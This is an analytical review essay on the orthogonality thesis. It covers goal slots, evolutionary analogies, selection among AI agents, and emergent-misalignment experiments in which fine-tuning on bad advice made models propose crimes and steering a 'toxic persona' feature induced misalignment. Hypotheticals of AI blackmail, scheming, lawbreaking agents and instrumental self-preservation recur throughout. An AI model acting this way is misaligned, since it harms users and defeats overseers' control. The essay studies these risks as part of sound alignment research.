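In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Beren Millidge discusses separability in terms of efficiency. He distinguishes orthogonality in design, where people could build an AI to optimize for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, where a single AI could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. His argument is about orthogonality at runtime, which the corridor planner has and the learned policy lacks.

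Engineers nevertheless build many agents more like the policy, because planning every step from scratch takes a lot of computation. Training can do that computation in advance and store the results as habits, though habits are less flexible than planning. An agent that learns only from reward may never acquire knowledge that its reward did not depend on. If its owners later want it to do something else that requires this knowledge, they will not find it in the agent's weights.

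To see the costs, imagine a robot in a warehouse with 1,000 locations, each of which connects to at most four others. There are three ways to equip it:

| Design | What it stores | Work at each move |
|---|---|---|
| Habits for one destination | 1,000 moves | Look up one move |
| Habits for every destination | 1,000,000 moves | Look up one move |
| A map and a planner | At most 4,000 links | Search up to 1,000 locations |

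A robot that only goes to the loading bay doesn't need the 999,000 extra moves or the search. Millidge generalizes from cases like this to a trade-off between specialization and flexibility. Full flexibility is one extreme, so we should not expect it by default. Humans and deep learning systems fall somewhere in between, and he thinks the future depends on how steeply the resources needed for flexibility rise at the levels of capability that near-term AI will reach.

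Several readers replied that the original thesis is only about what is possible, and that a combination can be possible even if it takes a lot of resources to build. One reader had taken orthogonality in design to be the core of the thesis and was confused until he reached the footnote where Millidge set it aside. Millidge agreed to move the distinction into the main text.

The reply is correct, and the paperclip maximizer shows why. It might save few resources by specializing in paperclips, even though it never has to switch goals. A warehouse robot can ignore nearly everything, but a paperclip maximizer would have to know about metallurgy, shipping, contracts and the people who might switch it off. Most other ambitious goals would require much the same knowledge. An agent with a very broad goal is therefore likely to need the least extra learning to pursue other goals, relative to what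 it has already learned.

Another reader drew a practical conclusion from Millidge's argument. If agents are easy to train towards goals close to their tasks and hard to train towards any others, then a chatbot should be easy to align with friendly conversation and hard to make power-seeking, while the reverse should hold for an agent that plays long-term games. On this view, alignment was easier in the chatbot era and will get harder as developers train agents to plan ahead.

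According to a further comment, large pretrained models have a limited version of runtime orthogonality. They can pursue almost any goal a human might plausibly have, because their training data included text about people pursuing such goals. A user can ask the same model to attack a proposal and then defend it, without retraining the model.

### Whether a trained agent has a goal slot

Carlsmith observed that some discussions of scheming treat a model as if it had a "goal-achieving engine" and a separate "goal slot", so that changing the slot's contents would immediately redirect the engine towards the new goal. In the corridor planner, the record of the reward's location is a goal slot, but the learned policy has no such slot.

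In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope contrast two views of what a goal is. According to goal realism, a goal is a basic fact about an agent that explains how it behaves. According to goal reductionism, which they accept, an agent has only a collection of habits triggered by different contexts, and attributing a goal to it is a way of summarizing those habits. They think counting arguments about goals tacitly require realism, because Huemer's rule forbids applying the principle of indifference to mere summaries of behaviour.

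Their evidence against goal slots is that networks trained as a whole for a task usually do better than networks assembled from reusable parts. They also quote Millidge on the resources that full flexibility requires. This is good evidence that a network will not have a slot that accepts every conceivable goal, but weaker evidence against a slot that accepts many. A language model that follows instructions must somehow represent the current instruction and use its abilities to carry it out. Whether the model also has standing goals of its own, and where they would be, is a separate question.

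Belrose and Pope also argue that a system with an explicit objective may not pursue that objective in any general sense. They imagine a hospital planning system that uses a language model to generate $N$ possible plans for an operation. A classifier trained on past cases estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. On their argument, it doesn't follow that the system has a general goal of avoiding lawsuits, or that with enough computing power it would blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery.

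They expect something much sillier. The classifier has only learned which features of a plan went with lawsuits in the past, so a very thorough search would find a plan that exaggerates the safe-looking features, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. Suppose that the language model proposes this plan once in 10,000 times and that the classifier prefers it to all the others. The chance that the system picks it is

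$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^N$$

or about 0.1 per cent when $N$ is 10, 63 per cent when $N$ is 10,000 and over 99.9 per cent when $N$ is 100,000. More searching makes the hospital's plans worse without making the system any more cunning.

The example shows that an internal score and a system's overall goal can differ, but it relies on a classifier that scores plans by their wording. If a planner accurately predicted each plan's consequences and scored those, blackmail would score well whenever it would work. Belrose and Pope admit that real internal search would be unlikely to resemble their example, but maintain that it would have the same basic dynamics. That may be true of a search whose scorer merely helped produce good outputs in training, but it is less plausible for an agent whose developers rewarded it for plans that succeed.

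Reductionism also leaves most of the danger in place. The factory agent described earlier makes paperclips only until it is free to make staples. A reductionist can say that the agent had a habit of switching to staples, rather than a secret desire to make them all along, but the owners lose the factory either way.

Belrose and Pope's own position allows for such an agent, because they hold that goals can differ only if behaviour would differ in some possible situation. They take comfort that training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter, and they accuse realists of repeating the philosopher Jerry Fodor's mistake about frogs and flies. A critic answered that training shapes behaviour in situations like those in training. If an AI later meets only such situations, it cannot tell that training has ended, and nobody should expect a sudden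 betrayal. The claim that it will meet only such situations needs a separate argument.

Under reductionism, researchers should predict an agent's goals from the patterns of behaviour in its training data, and ask which of those patterns will take over in unfamiliar situations. Reductionism gives no reason to imagine that training fills a slot with a goal from an enormous list. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is still unclear which patterns will take over, and how such patterns play out in agents that run for a long time.

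### Whether capable models fail consistently

If a trained agent is a bundle of habits, its mistakes might be scattered instead of serving one wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistent language models' failures are. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

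Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

A multiple-choice question with four options, A to D, shows how the measure works. Suppose that A is correct and that we use squared error, one of several versions that gave them similar results:

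| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Each option 25% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| A 70% of the time, the others 10% each | 0.12 | 0.48 | 80% |

The model in the last row is the most accurate and also the most "incoherent". A high incoherence value means that a model's errors are inconsistent, not that it makes many of them.

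Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, software repair tasks and safety questions. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer-than-median reasoning were about as accurate as shorter ones but clearly less coherent.

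Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The errors they did make were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

Averaging several attempts removes much of the inconsistency. One experiment collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and combined them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, while bias stayed the same. An agent that acts in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo one before making the next.

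Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They argue in part that optimizers of a fixed objective have measure zero among all dynamical systems, so we should not expect AI to act like one without considerable effort. Like other counting arguments, this one is weakened by the fact that developers do not pick systems at random. They do make a considerable effort, since they reward agents for achieving results.

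Their measurements are stronger evidence, but they concern answers more than goals. A student with a stable goal of passing an exam may still answer incoherently, giving a different wrong answer each time she tries a problem that is too hard for her. The test would also fail to detect a schemer, which would do its best to give the right answers. Hägele and colleagues also say that their tasks involved no meaningful error in what developers had rewarded. Where there is such an error, they worry that it would become the main source of mistakes as models improve, because variance and the model's departures from its training objective would both shrink towards zero.

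One of their experiments directly tested whether a network learns an objective and the ability to pursue it at the same rate. They trained networks of different sizes to imitate, step by step, a program that moves towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Then they had each network generate its own steps from new starting points. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. The networks therefore learned the objective sooner than the ability to pursue it reliably.

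But the lowest point never moved, like the coin in the original CoinRun training. A network that had learned to head for that location would have scored as well as one that had learned to go downhill wherever the lowest point was.

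## What evolution suggests about the goals of capable agents

Evolution is the only process we know of that has produced general intelligence without a designer. Like gradient descent, it makes many small changes to a system and tends to keep those that do well by some criterion, in this case leaving descendants. Animals are therefore a second set of capable agents to examine, alongside trained networks.

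Animals' goals fall within a fairly narrow range, and Bostrom expects the same of evolved creatures elsewhere. He would not be surprised if a random intelligent alien had motives related to food, temperature, injury, predators or the protection of its offspring. A member of a social species might also be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and care about its reputation. But he says an artificial mind need not care about any of these things, which is a claim about what minds are possible rather than, as with the aliens, what minds are likely.

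He also shows how easily such predictions go too far. Following Yudkowsky, he cites old science fiction magazine covers that showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. An alien might well have a drive to reproduce, but that is no reason to think it would find humans attractive.

### Intelligence, ancestry and social life

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, propose that human values combine values shared by all mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the shared mammalian values, they rely on Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who identified seven emotional systems common to mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. The panic system, for example, makes a young animal distressed when it loses its mother. The circuits for these systems are concentrated below the cortex, and Panksepp holds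 that living species differ less in these old circuits than in their higher cortical abilities.

If he is right, a mouse and a mathematician have much the same basic drives despite an enormous difference in intelligence, which suggests that intelligence did not create the drives. Learning that a mammal is clever would also tell us little about its basic drives, but this is only weak evidence for the independence reading, because mammals inherited these circuits from a common ancestor. Thousands of species are therefore close to a single observation, much as copies of one trained model are.

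Animals that evolved intelligence separately provide a better test. Octopuses can solve puzzles, and their last common ancestor with mammals lived more than 500 million years ago. Most live alone, and a mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so they have little use for lasting attachments. Crows are also only distantly related to mammals, but they raise their young and often form long-term pairs. This small comparison suggests that attachment is tied more to how an animal lives than to how intelligent it is.

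Octopuses, crows and mammals all look for food and avoid harm. So do bacteria, which change direction when food becomes scarcer or a poison more concentrated. These drives are far older than intelligence, and selection for survival and reproduction explains them well enough without appealing to intelligence. An artificial agent may be as intelligent as an animal without having undergone this selection, so it may not share these drives.

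Sarma and Hay do not expect a machine to acquire mammalian values by becoming intelligent. They suggest that builders could give it those values as a rough starting point, which it would refine by observing people. They also warn that goals and abilities are not fully independent, because a goal partly determines which abilities an agent needs. For example, a system that finds a family's best photographs needs computer vision but not computer algebra.

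### Heylighen's case for inseparable values

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) makes the much stronger claim that intelligence cannot exist without built-in values. He also argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge.

Heylighen's argument begins with what living things must do to stay alive. Unlike a river in a drought, a thirsty animal goes looking for water. An organism must constantly rebuild itself from food and other resources, and it dies if this process stops, so some conditions are good for it and others are bad. He traces all values, which he defines broadly as systematic preferences, to this difference.

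Organisms evolved mechanisms that steer them away from harm before it kills them. An animal that ate every berry it found might die before it learned which ones were poisonous. If bitterness makes it spit a poisonous berry out, the animal avoids a mistake that natural selection would otherwise have weeded out by killing it. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms "vicarious selectors". Later selectors work at longer range, so a person who sees a thorn bush can imagine the pain and walk around it. Humans have many such selectors, which often conflict, and Heylighen denies that the brain ever combines them into a single score.

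He then argues that knowledge and values evolved together. Vision picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the background. A foul smell is both unpleasant and an implicit prediction of illness. What an animal learns about the world depends on its needs, and in this sense evolved intelligence is laden with values.

So far this is a plausible account of animals. Heylighen extends it to all intelligence by appealing to the "frame problem", the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter. In chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are

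$$30^{60} \approx 4 \times 10^{88}$$

sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. He concludes that an intelligent agent needs values to tell it what is relevant before it starts to reason.

Chess fits Heylighen's argument poorly. Chess programs beat every human player while examining far fewer than $10^{88}$ sequences, because they score positions and concentrate on promising moves. These scores are values by Heylighen's definition, since they are systematic preferences, but they concern only chess. The frame problem shows that an agent needs some preferences to guide its attention, but the orthogonality thesis is about which preferences those can be. An agent with good hunches about what affects paperclip production could use them to maximize paperclips.

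Heylighen argues that no agent could list everything that might interfere with making paperclips, from hurricanes and termites to nesting birds, let alone work out how to prevent it all. But managers of ordinary factories can't do this either. They cope by dealing with the most likely problems, and a paperclip maximizer could do so too.

### From human text to human values

Heylighen argues that language models avoid the frame problem by predicting plausible continuations of text. Their training texts reflect the values of the people who wrote them. A model given the words "Killing innocent people is" is very likely to continue with something like "morally wrong" and very unlikely to continue with "OK". He thinks plans are filtered in the same way. A model asked to maximize paperclip production might consider new molecular techniques, but he puts the probability that it would suggest using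 human flesh at "zero", because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

This is the weakest part of the argument. Heylighen says that the training texts are highly unlikely to include criminal plans, but novels, court reports and histories are full of them. To predict such texts well, a model has to learn both what a swindler would say to a victim and what a judge would say to the swindler. It learns which values people express in which contexts, such as a fictional murderer's diary or an advice column. Heylighen himself observes that a model's answers to different prompts can imply inconsistent values. Learning from human text therefore enables a model to imitate a wide range of human motives, but does not determine which of them will govern its actions.

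Asking a model to complete a sentence about killing tests only whether it knows what people think of killing. It doesn't test how the model would act, since someone can sincerely describe blackmail as wrong and still resort to it under pressure.

Reinforcement learning exposes another gap in Heylighen's argument. Heylighen says that a model selects each step of a plan for its plausibility, but this describes pretraining better than it describes an agent rewarded for results. Such rewards can make a rare continuation common if the model produces it often enough during training to be rewarded for it. The model may never produce the plan to use human flesh during training, but it will produce less grotesque plans that could be rewarded.

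Heylighen gives the example of an AI whose user is about to lose a job. The AI might look for incriminating evidence about the user's boss and use it for blackmail. He thinks developers can prevent this with guardrails, meaning training that teaches a model to reject unethical requests and methods. But guardrails would be unnecessary here if learning from human text already filtered out unethical steps. It doesn't filter out blackmail, because people do it and write about it.

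The argument does support the more modest conclusion that a model trained on human writing is much more likely to make recognizably human plans than an agent with a goal drawn at random from the space of possible minds. If the model's understanding of human values also improves as it becomes more capable, that would count against the independence reading for language models. This doesn't affect the possibility reading, because facts about language models cannot rule out other kinds of agents.

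Heylighen also argues that language models have no drive to survive or dominate, since people select them for usefulness and they have never had to compete for food. This removes one source of such behaviour, but instrumental convergence doesn't depend on an evolved drive and could still give an agent a reason to preserve itself.

### Flies and black dots

A vicarious selector is only a proxy for fitness, and it can favour behaviour that lowers fitness, as when an animal eats a poisonous fruit because it tastes sweet. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that this sort of gap raised a problem for the theory of natural selection itself. In a pond where the small black dots that drift past are usually flies, a frog that aims at flies and one that aims at black dots will snap at the same things and leave the same number of offspring. Fodor concluded that selection could not have favoured frogs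 that aim at flies over frogs that aim at dots.

According to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the philosopher Alex Rosenberg replies that Fodor wrongly assumes the frog has an inner goal with a precise content. People describe the frog as aiming at flies because they see a regularity in its behavior, and that description has no sharp boundaries. On Rosenberg's view, there is no further fact about the frog's goal for selection to determine. Belrose and Pope think the same is true of trained networks.

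Rosenberg is probably right that nothing inside the frog represents "fly" as opposed to "small dark moving thing". But we can still ask what the frog will do when a small dark moving thing isn't a fly. If someone flicks black pellets past it, a frog that snaps at any moving dot will fill its stomach with pellets. Natural selection can remove this weakness only if such pellets, or something like them, turn up in the pond. Similarly, training can select only between motivations that lead to different behaviour during training.

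### Human evolution as a warning

People are in a similar position to the frog. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but very few people aim to spread their own. They want sweet food, sex, friendship and status, which tended to accompany reproduction in the ancestral environment. Then human intelligence changed the environment. People now use contraception to have sex without children, and artificial sweeteners to enjoy sweetness without the calories.

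Yudkowsky and Soares, among others, take this as a warning about AI. Evolution selected for one consistent criterion over an immense number of generations, yet the most intelligent animals it produced don't care about that criterion. The gap between what they wanted and what evolution selected for had little effect until they were capable enough to create new options. If training works the same way, developers could reward an agent for exactly what they want, see good results for a long time, and discover that it has been pursuing something else only when it is powerful enough to get it.

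Quintin Pope thinks the analogy between evolution and training fails because evolution chose learning rules, whereas gradient descent shapes learned behaviour directly. Natural selection acts on genomes, which guide the growth of a brain that finds certain things rewarding. The genome does not contain the person's adult goals, which are acquired later through experience. It is far too small to specify what each connection in the brain should learn. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, and the brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so there is roughly one bit for every 17,000 connections.

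On this view, the gap between human desires and reproductive fitness shows what can happen when a search over learning rules is followed by a lifetime of learning that the search cannot correct. Training an AI is more like the learning within that lifetime, and there people do tend to want what their brains rewarded. Someone likes ice cream, for example, because eating it was rewarding. Selection could not discourage that taste because no ancestor ever encountered ice cream, whereas engineers who notice an AI developing an unwanted taste can change the reward and continue training.

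Pope has identified a real difference, so the size of the human failure can't be used as an estimate for gradient descent. But a proxy can replace the intended goal even without a genome in between, as when the CoinRun agent learned to go right although gradient descent adjusted its weights directly. Adding a little variety to the levels was enough to change what the agent learned, which supports Pope. Evolution has had no comparable chance to correct for modern contraception, which has been widely available for only a few generations.

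Learning within a lifetime isn't entirely reassuring either, because a child whose parents punish every lie they detect may become honest or may learn to lie only when the parents cannot check. The outcome depends on the child and on how often the parents can check, and similar facts about an AI would matter just as much. Human evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and produce capable agents that want another. But it is a single case of a different process, so it is weak evidence about how often training will do the same.

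### Selection among AIs

A form of selection may also act on AIs after training, since developers and customers copy some systems and abandon others. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If so, the most influential AIs are likely to be selfish.

The first premise requires AIs to vary, to pass on their traits and to differ in how well they spread. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between countries to meet these conditions. For example, a company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options and will sometimes make more money, so other companies will copy it. Copying software is fast, so many generations of AIs could pass within a human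 lifetime.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses "selfish" for any trait that expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that puts people out of work counts as selfish even if it has no idea what a human is. Selection for such traits could be harmful without giving any AI a selfish final goal.

The second premise depends on who does the selecting. Heylighen points out that people choose AIs for their usefulness, which makes them submissive, sometimes to the point of flattering users with dangerous delusions. But he says agents that can copy themselves without being useful to anyone might evolve a drive to compete with people for electricity. In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in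 which they do not. They want AI reproduction to stay under central human control, which the Hungarian research network HUN-REN says must be "absolute and complete". The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in the same journal that AI is "domesticated, not feral" and not yet a Darwinian threat.

A few experiments have applied selection to language-model agents. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of twelve agents play a game in which one agent can give up some of its resources and another receives double the amount. Everyone gains if all are generous, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping what it has. After twelve rounds, the richest six survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading those of the survivors. The same selection rule had different effects on different models. Over ten generations,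 groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned much more than groups running on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which in turn did better than those running on GPT-4o.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton et al., 2025) puts cooperation in this experiment at around 80 to 90 per cent for Claude, about 70 per cent and falling for GPT-4, and often below 60 per cent for Gemini. But Gemini earned more than GPT-4o, which is hard to reconcile with these figures, so only Claude's lead seems secure.

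Newer models have done worse in larger groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) covers Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three games that set private gain against the common good. When simulated users copied whichever agents earned the most, selfish strategies took over large groups in all three games, and everyone ended up poorer. In groups of four, cooperation partly survived in two of the games. As a group grows, each member gets back a smaller share of what it contributes. If the group doubles every contribution and divides the total equally, an agent that gives one unit gets back half a unit in a group of four, but only a fiftieth of a unit in a group of a hundred. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, either of which would slow the copying.

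In both experiments, competition for resources was part of the game. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) removed any possibility of strategy. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered one arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Nobody told the agents they were in a market, and they had no memory or feedback.

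Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined it 500 for a wrong answer, so it had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. The other ignored mistakes but charged one unit for every token the agent wrote. Bankrupt agents gave way to new ones, whose prompts were altered copies of those of the most profitable survivors. In a third condition there was no money, and two agents chosen at random were replaced each round. The averages over ten runs were:

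| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The second market neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy, but accuracy collapsed because prompts evolved into instructions such as "You are a silent calculator", and the model needs to write out its working to get the sums right. Prompts in the first market told agents to double-check their calculations. Accuracy also rose under random replacement, though not by a statistically significant amount. This may mean that the model tends to make prompts more thorough whenever it rewrites them, a bias that would operate alongside selection.

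All the agents ran on the same model, so the two markets produced opposite behaviour without any change in the model's underlying ability. Pilgrim and colleagues liken the cheap, useless answers to the selfish behaviour that Hendrycks predicted. But the agents never knew they were competing, and the experiment gives no reason to think any of them acquired a new final goal.

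## Whether language models learn human values along with human knowledge

All the agents in that simulated market ran on one language model, which had learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Heylighen thinks that a model like this absorbs human values as it absorbs human knowledge. His claim is one version of the entanglement argument, which has three premises:

1. The most capable AI systems learn from what people have written and done.
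2. To predict people well, a system has to learn what they care about.
3. Training can't easily give a system this understanding without also making it care about roughly the same things.

If all three are true, highly capable systems will probably have roughly human values. That would undermine the likelihood reading of the orthogonality thesis but not the possibility reading, because it concerns only which agents are likely.

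The second premise is the easiest to accept. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A model can't continue the story plausibly without some grasp of ambition and loyalty. The first premise is true of pretraining but less true of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Most of the disagreement is about the third premise.

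Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's defence of the third premise. In 2020 Railton suggested that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If the two abilities have a common basis, he wrote, then moral responsiveness in a highly intelligent machine might be "not easily removed without serious impairment of other aspects of general intelligence". He claims only that morality might come with intelligence by default, not that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

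### Learning a goal by reasoning about it

Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, reaches a similar conclusion from the difficulty of specifying complex goals. Even to specify "maximize paperclips", a programmer would have to decide whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether something is still a paperclip if there is no paper left for it to hold. Nobody could settle all such questions in advance, so a machine with a complex final goal would have to learn what that goal is.

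It is hard to see how a machine could learn a final goal. An agent can learn an instrumental goal by checking whether it serves some further goal. But if it corrects its final goal against a further standard, that standard seems to have been its real final goal. If it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary and the agent hasn't learned anything. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard, meaning a good fit between possible versions of the goal, ways of achieving it and beliefs about the world. For example, a goal that both required and prohibited tiny paperclips would be incoherent, and the agent would have to revise it.

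Petersen then argues that coherence leads to ethics. Software can copy, split and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between an agent's future self and a separate descendant that carries on its goal. The agent will want its successors to pursue that goal. By the same reasoning, he thinks, it should see itself as the successor of its designers and consult their purposes, from which it would learn that they wanted useful paperclips. The designers' goals are connected to other people's goals. An agent that tried to make all these goals cohere would be doing something very close to ethical reasoning.

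Each step is controversial, and Petersen puts the probability that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at only about 30 per cent. Six independent steps, each 82 per cent likely, would give about the same figure ($0.82^6 \approx 0.30$). He also makes an exception for simple goals that a programmer could specify exactly, such as maximizing the number of objects of a certain alloy and shape. The machine would then have nothing to learn, and "we would still be in serious trouble".

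The step from successors to designers is the weakest in Petersen's argument. An agent has a reason to care what its successors want, because they will advance or frustrate its goal. It has no similar reason to adopt its designers' purposes unless it already wants what they wanted. Petersen also assumes that an agent gets a complex goal either from a programmer or by reasoning, but gradient descent is a third possibility. It trained the CoinRun agent to run right by changing its weights, and the agent never reasoned about what its goal should be.

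Petersen's account applies better to instructions. When a user asks a language model for more paperclips, the model has to work out what the user would count as a paperclip, and its knowledge of people helps. But that knowledge doesn't explain why the model tries to fulfil the request.

### Knowing what people value and caring about it

Dung responds to the entanglement argument by arguing that the orthogonality thesis is about final goals, and that moral understanding is not a final goal. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still not care what it ought to do. If its only final goal was to make paperclips, it would normally have no motive to reconsider that goal, for the reason Yudkowsky gave.

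People do sometimes seem to change their final goals after reflection, as Scrooge does when he comes to value company over money. Dung answers that if our final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, then we don't revise them. Dung adds that even if people do revise their final goals, machines may be different, because something other than their reasoning may determine their goals.

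He also considers an argument that a superintelligence would have to be motivated to act morally. The argument assumes that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it, a view philosophers call internalism. Among specialists in the foundations of ethics, about 65 per cent accept or lean towards objective moral truths and about 41 per cent accept or lean towards internalism, but those who hold the first view are less likely to hold the second.

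Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine tells us that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, an internalist will conclude that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, but the machine is no less dangerous for that.

These replies show that moral knowledge does not guarantee moral motivation. They don't refute Railton, who was talking about what usually develops together. On this point, Dung appeals to reinforcement learning, in which engineers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function. Some game-playing agents, for example, have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game. Dung assumes that the reward function determines the agent's final goal, and the CoinRun results contradict that assumption. But an agent that learned to run right when it was rewarded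 for collecting coins is no more moral than one that wants coins, so correcting this mistake doesn't help Railton. Dung leaves open the harder question of whether a system could learn a very wide range of real-world skills no matter what it was rewarded for.

To test the third premise on language models, researchers would have to change a model's values and see whether its abilities suffered. Some experiments since 2025 come close to this.

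### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on programming requests answered with code that contained security holes. (Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a small set of examples.) The models then gave malicious answers, including calls to enslave humanity, to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not occur when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational.

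Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result with GPT-4o and 6,000 programming requests in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They also produced 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Then they fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and asked it 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

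Training on any of the sets of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, but training on good advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained to give bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. Misalignment appeared when only a quarter of the health advice was bad, but three quarters of the code had to be insecure.

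Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it had some narrow faults, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but was not broadly malicious. Fine-tuning it on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the same process made the ordinary version. Its mostly benign behaviour before fine-tuning gives the entanglement argument some support, although its training as a helpful assistant may also have contributed to that behaviour.

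The effect was just as easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced GPT-4o's misalignment score to 0.1 per cent, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. But on a broader test, some bad behaviour persisted after more training. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

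These results count against Railton's prediction, at least for language models. A small amount of training removed much of the models' decent behaviour, but most of their answers were still coherent. Wang and colleagues cite another experiment in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time and coherent ones 99 per cent of the time. Coherence is only a rough measure of intelligence, so a thorough test would also compare the models' scores on difficult tasks. Still, these results don't suggest that a model becomes much less capable when it loses its values.

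In these results, some of a model's values are entangled with each other rather than with its knowledge. Training on insecure code also made the models cruel and power-hungry, because different kinds of bad conduct were connected in some way. The experiments show that a model's values are easy to shift, and suggest that they shift in familiar ways, since the altered models behaved like villains rather than adopting arbitrary goals such as collecting staples.

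### Looking for the villain inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for this connection inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a direction $d$ in the space of possible activity. Researchers can test what a feature does by adding some multiple of that direction to the activity $h$ while the model is running:

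$$h' = h + \alpha\, d$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. The autoencoder found 2.1 million features, and Wang and colleagues tested each of the 1,000 that had become most active after training on bad data.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active in ordinary text on speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made normal GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the altered models. Several of the other influential features concerned sarcasm or satire. The toxic persona feature was noticeably more active even when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad and the model still gave no misaligned answers in the main test.

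Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using subtly harmful advice about medicine, law and security. They asked each model eight questions, thirty times each. After training on harmful advice, between 17 and 35 per cent of answers were misaligned. After training on good advice in the same subjects, no model gave more than one misaligned answer out of 240. Harmful advice also raised the share of incoherent answers from 1–8 per cent to 4–18 per cent.

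A single feature in the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, could make 62 per cent of its answers misaligned without any harmful training. This was an extreme case, as only about a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues picked out as suspicious had a clear effect. The amount a feature's activity had changed did not predict the size of its effect. But features picked at random from the same pool had almost no effect.

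The researchers then searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains, domination, and machines or people bent on harm. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, which suggests that reading about such characters is not enough to make a model imitate them. Training on the same material did change behaviour once a language model had rewritten it as questions and answers.

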